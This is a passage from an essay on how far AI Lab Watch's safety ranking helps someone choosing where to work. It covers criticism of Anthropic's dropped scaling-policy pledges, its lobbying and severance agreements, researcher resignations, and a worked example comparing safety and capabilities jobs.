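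Hiring offers better evidence of laundering. Samin writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, although they wouldn't do that work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The number is his estimate, but the reasoning he attributes to them is very close to Stein-Perlman's. If he is right, people are speeding up AI because they believe one company is less bad than the others. AI Lab Watch can at most have reinforced that belief, because Anthropic's founders had been promising recruits since 2021 that the company would put safety first.

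Samin also claims that Jack Clark, who speaks for Anthropic on policy, talks about alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists when he talks to officials about extinction. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's list had given an example from May 2024, in which Clark answered a senator's open question by saying the greatest risk was that America wouldn't use AI. By the commenter's account, he didn't mention existential risk. This is a fair criticism of Clark's answer, but it doesn't show that legislators trusted Anthropic more because of its reputation for safety.

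### Samin's case against Anthropic

In November 2025, Samin published a long argument that Anthropic's leaders can't be trusted and that people working on capabilities there should demand better governance or consider stopping. He agreed that the other frontier companies are worse, but said Anthropic is much closer to an ordinary AI company trying to win the race than its staff and supporters believe.

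The easiest part to check concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because anyone can compare the versions. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It later removed that promise without mentioning the removal in the list of changes. It had also promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the change only in the notes to a later version. If Anthropic had been proud of its reasons, it would presumably have announced them.

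Samin also reported that two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, left talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own description did push the frontier, and Samin wrote that its new models now do so routinely. Some employees had earlier responded that this was never an explicit policy, only something the company was generally trying to do at the time. Without a record of the conversations, it's hard to tell whether Anthropic broke a promise or the investors misunderstood, though a misunderstanding that helped the company raise money would also be worrying.

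His most disputed claims are about lobbying, and they rest partly on anonymous sources. He wrote that Anthropic worked hard to weaken SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, tried to kill it, and behaved better than its rivals only because its own staff objected. One of Anthropic's defenders in the comments rated these three claims "complicated, false, and false". According to the defender, Anthropic was trying to turn a strong bill that couldn't succeed into a weaker one that could, and the governor vetoed it anyway. When asked to explain further, the defender said that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of context. That may well be true, but it puts outsiders in the same position as aysja in 2024, who was told that things would look better to people who knew what was happening behind the scenes.

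Anthropic had by then endorsed SB 53, the lighter California bill, saying that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. So Anthropic doesn't oppose every state law on AI. Samin's narrower complaint, that Anthropic wants nothing stronger than transparency rules, is the same as Stein-Perlman's.

If Samin is right about the staff, his story also counts against the laundering account. People joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and when the company opposed the bill, they pushed back until it softened its position. Samin sees this as a company managing its image for its employees, but the reputation still constrained the company, because it had attracted people who took it seriously.

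His section on severance agreements is among the best evidence that exposure works. Some departing Anthropic employees had signed agreements not to criticize the company or to disclose the agreements themselves. OpenAI abandoned a similar practice after it became public in May 2024, and in July Oliver Habryka revealed that Anthropic had such agreements too. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied that the company had recently been removing the terms, that it wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns, and that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called the claim of unclear wording a straightforward lie, and Neel Nanda, who had signed an agreement, confirmed that his explicitly forbade him to discuss it. Anthropic has since released him. By McCandlish's account the change was already under way, but the company admitted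 to the agreements only after an outsider exposed them.

### The 2026 change to Anthropic's policy

Pausing is about the most expensive measure on any safety list, so Anthropic's pledge to pause was a hard test of whether a good reputation makes a company keep its commitments. Anthropic (2026) dropped the pledge on February 24, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The company's main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the danger depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In comments to Business Insider reported by Firstpost, the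 company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would eventually make such policies law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar frameworks, so its example had some effect. But Stein-Perlman found most of the industry's frameworks toothless, and in its 2026 explanation Anthropic in effect admitted that its rivals had copied the form of its policy without accepting the limits it was meant to impose.

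*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. In the comments, readers argued over an earlier text that explained such commitments as a promise to delay a model "if needed". One thought it would be "kinda weird" if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic may have kept to the letter of its policy, but anyone who trusted the company because of the pledge was relying on a weaker commitment than it appeared to be.

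The critical review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* finds another problem with the new policy, which sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep AI safe but doesn't commit Anthropic to doing it. If Anthropic does less, its safeguards are insufficient by its own standard.

Anthropic's reasoning is essentially the argument Stein-Perlman used to defend it in 2024, but the weakness is easier to see when a company makes the argument than when a commentator does. The argument applies however dangerous the models become, as long as one less careful rival keeps going. It also depends on Anthropic being safer than that rival, and every commitment Anthropic drops makes the difference smaller.

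According to Slashdot, Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. This policy holds Anthropic to its competitors' level rather than to a fixed standard. Anthropic could have lost five points on AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scorecard and still kept such a promise.

Anthropic has also moved somewhat toward what TsviBT asked for. In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash describes a post in which the company discussed slowdowns and AI that improves itself, and promised to research verification (checking whether everyone is keeping to an agreement) and to talk to policymakers about it. Without verification, no company could safely slow down based on its rivals' promises. Akash, who had criticized Anthropic's communications before, thought the post was probably the best statement on AI risk from any frontier company in recent memory. By his description, though, it still falls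 short of telling the public that nobody has a credible plan and asking the whole industry to stop.

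## What a safety ranking can tell someone choosing where to work

AI Lab Watch ranked Anthropic first on safety, but the ranking only compares the company with its rivals. An engineer with an offer from Anthropic who wants to make AI safer also needs to know whether the world is better off with the company than without it, what would change if they took the role rather than the next candidate doing so, and what they would do otherwise. People who accept the ranking often answer these questions differently.

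### Less harmful can still be harmful

One forum user asked readers to suppose that the worst AI lab has an influence of −100 on the future for each dollar it spends, a lab half as bad has −50, and a lab that does good might have +50. The −50 lab is much better than the worst one, but every dollar it spends still makes the future worse. AI Lab Watch's percentages can't show whether a company's influence is positive or negative, because a score of 0% means the company earned no marks, not that it does no harm.

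One person who replied guessed that if an average company is at −100, Anthropic is at −75. They thought Anthropic made things worse by adding competition, though a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. They also saw a significant chance, below 50%, that Anthropic had the worst actual effects of any company, because its attention to safety might create false confidence and prevent good regulation. Another person was uncertain by orders of magnitude but gave only negative numbers. Nobody showed a calculation behind these guesses.

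The scale also measures harm per dollar, so a more careful company at −50 does more total harm than one at −100 if it spends three times as much.

Joe Carlsmith disagrees that Anthropic does harm on balance. After nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, mostly studying risks from AI, he took a job in late 2025 helping to specify how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that frontier companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like.

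Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on this, though. A new employee usually strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knows people doing what he considers good safety work at institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an engineer can work at AI company A, AI company B, or a nonprofit that tests models. A ranks above B on safety, but both companies do harm on balance. Each unit of help the engineer gives a company does 50 points of harm at A and 100 at B. A capabilities job provides one unit of help. A safety job provides 0.4 units, because it makes the company's products more useful and improves its reputation, but the safety work itself also does 80 points of good. All the figures are invented, and they measure the difference between hiring this engineer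 and hiring the next candidate.

| Job | Good from safety work | Harm from helping the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at A | +80 | −20 | +60 |
| Safety at B | +80 | −40 | +40 |
| Testing at the nonprofit | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Capabilities at A | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Capabilities at B | 0 | −100 | −100 |

The engineer should take the safety job at A and turn down the capabilities job there, although A's rank is the same in both cases.

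The best choice also depends on things the ranking doesn't cover. If the leaders of both companies ignore half of what their safety teams recommend, the good from each safety job might fall to 40. The totals would then be 20 at A and 0 at B, and the engineer should go to the nonprofit. If the leaders do listen, but B has so few safety staff that the same work does 130 points of good there, the safety job at B totals 90 and beats the one at A. A difference like this could justify moving to a lower-ranked company. Hawley (2026) reports in *A 'World in Peril'* that Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left in early 2026 to become head of preparedness at OpenAI, which uses that term for work on severe risks. Scandinaro said there was a lot of work to do and little time, but didn't compare the two companies.

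### Advice for people considering Anthropic

One blogger, who had come to regret being too critical of Anthropic, asks capabilities workers to go there, with DeepMind as second choice. This advice is only for people who can't be persuaded to work on safety or leave AI. A ranking is most useful to them because they have already decided to do the work and only have to choose the company. In the example, someone who would otherwise do capabilities work at B does 50 points less harm by doing it at A. The danger is that people who would otherwise have stayed out will also read the advice and feel better about joining. The blogger's reasons included a tentative belief that OpenAI had no safety team. OpenAI has one now, so that part of the comparison needs rechecking.

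Mikhail Samin, whose case against Anthropic came up earlier, tells people who must work there to work on alignment, not capabilities. Someone arguing with him pointed out that the world spends about $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities, so a company that adds equally to both should speed up safety much more. On those figures, an extra billion dollars for each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by half a percent. But an individual can add to safety alone, and if safety is so short of money and people, that is a reason to take the safety job rather than the capabilities job, which is roughly Samin's advice. Another commenter objected that safety research has had no breakthroughs comparable to those in capabilities and that its results may help capabilities anyway, which, if true, makes even the safety job hard to defend.

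Samin urges people to treat Anthropic like any other company in the AI race. That means asking it for the same evidence they would ask OpenAI for, and not accepting its founding story as a substitute. This is good advice even for someone who thinks Samin is wrong about the company's motives.

Remmelt Ellen objects to career advisers sending people to Anthropic. Ellen argues that Anthropic's founders sped up the race while still at OpenAI, by scaling up its language models as fast as they could and publishing how scaling worked, and then started a competitor. Ellen thinks people should therefore judge Anthropic by its original promise to put safety first, and that it failed by that standard. Ellen calls the argument a countercase rather than a balanced analysis, and concedes that it probably doesn't apply to the work of people who joined later. That concession matters a lot to someone choosing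 a job, because the founders' record is good evidence about whether Anthropic's existence has helped and how far to trust its leaders, but much weaker evidence about what one more security engineer would do there now.

The advisers Ellen has in mind are at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), is more cautious than Ellen's complaint suggests. Its official recommendation is "it's complicated". It favors roles in safety research, governance and information security, and advises against most others unless the candidate trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. According to the guide, protecting powerful models from theft is useful at any company, responsible or not, but the value of communications work depends heavily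 on how responsible the company is. So the ranking matters most for the jobs the guide most cautions against.

It also rejects the excuse that someone else would take a harmful job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably be less effective and do less harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talented people.

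Ellen's case is stronger on how the guide treats particular companies. The guide lists three episodes that cast doubt on OpenAI and none about Anthropic, and its last big revision came well before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It also sends readers to AI Lab Watch as if Stein-Perlman were still updating it. It repeats the old ranking of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, without the scores, although DeepMind had overtaken OpenAI by 2025. The surrounding warnings make this fairly harmless, but a candidate shouldn't treat the guide as a current assessment of these companies.

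The guide discloses a possible conflict of interest in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### What a new recruit can change

If Stein-Perlman is right that safety at DeepMind and Anthropic currently depends more on leaders' willingness to make sacrifices than on better plans, a recruit who mainly contributes another good plan adds to something the company already has. Very few new employees can change what leaders are willing to sacrifice. But a recruit who makes a safety measure cheaper could be worth more than one who brings another plan, because leaders who refuse to pay for expensive monitoring might accept a cheap version. A recruit who produces evidence of danger that leaders find hard to dismiss could also be worth more.

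In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), a safety researcher there, describes months of trying to stop Google from agreeing without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body, and improved it with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. About 250 colleagues signed a petition he organized, asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to act. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was in court against the Pentagon. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation.

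The press reported in late April that Google had signed the contract. Turner says its wording on weapons and surveillance isn't binding. He resigned, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and was unemployed when he wrote the essay.

This is one person's account, and it concerns a military contract, not technical safety. But it fits Stein-Perlman's diagnosis well, because there was a detailed plan and the people in charge didn't adopt it. Turner had judged from the start that Google wouldn't care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might care about losing ten people it couldn't easily replace, who are unlikely to include a new recruit.

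Employees sometimes influence their leaders' decisions. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier companies that they have influence they may soon lose. Its examples include OpenAI staff whose objections to the company's political activities led to "meaningful clarifications and commitments". OpenAI presumably gave up much less by making these than Google would have by refusing the Pentagon.

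None of AI Lab Watch's categories covered military contracts, so they wouldn't have helped a candidate predict Google's decision, and they gave Anthropic no credit for being willing to refuse such a contract. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic refused and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk". Turner cites Anthropic as a company that put ethics above profit and pressure. For a candidate who shared his concerns about this issue, Anthropic's refusal would have been a much stronger reason to prefer it than its lead in the scores.

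### Two departures from Anthropic

People also left Anthropic, the company at the top of the ranking. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, which Hawley reproduces, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from interconnected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) applied this remark to the safety team, but the letter refers to the organization and doesn't identify any specific decision. Sharma also praised his colleagues' integrity, said he had achieved what he wanted there, and hoped to study poetry. A candidate can't learn much from the letter about what, if anything, Anthropic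 did wrong.

Jacob Coxon was more specific when he quit in September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust anyone else to be as responsible.

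Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, but he stayed at the company. He and Coxon may disagree about Anthropic, but their jobs were also different. Coxon worked on training models and Hubinger works on making them safe, so they could believe the same things about the company and each still make the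 right choice about his own job.

### What to ask before accepting

A candidate can ask a prospective manager about the safety team's last expensive request, and whether the company's leaders agreed to it. Hearing that they delayed a release would be much better than hearing about the company's values. People who have left the team may answer more freely, unless they signed agreements that prevent them from criticizing the company. The candidate should also ask about those agreements, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have used them.

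A risk-reducing role can change, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for such roles to try out for others instead. Applicants may want to ask who can reassign the team they would join, and how much of its work goes into making the next model more capable or easier to sell.

Pay can also distort judgment. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking shares in the company when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith had already acknowledged the risk and planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares lose value. Someone who can't do that should probably ask whether the company would pay them differently.

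Before he started, Carlsmith also settled what he could publish. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said that if the job kept him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. Before they start, other candidates could write down their own conditions for leaving and give a copy to a friend outside the company.
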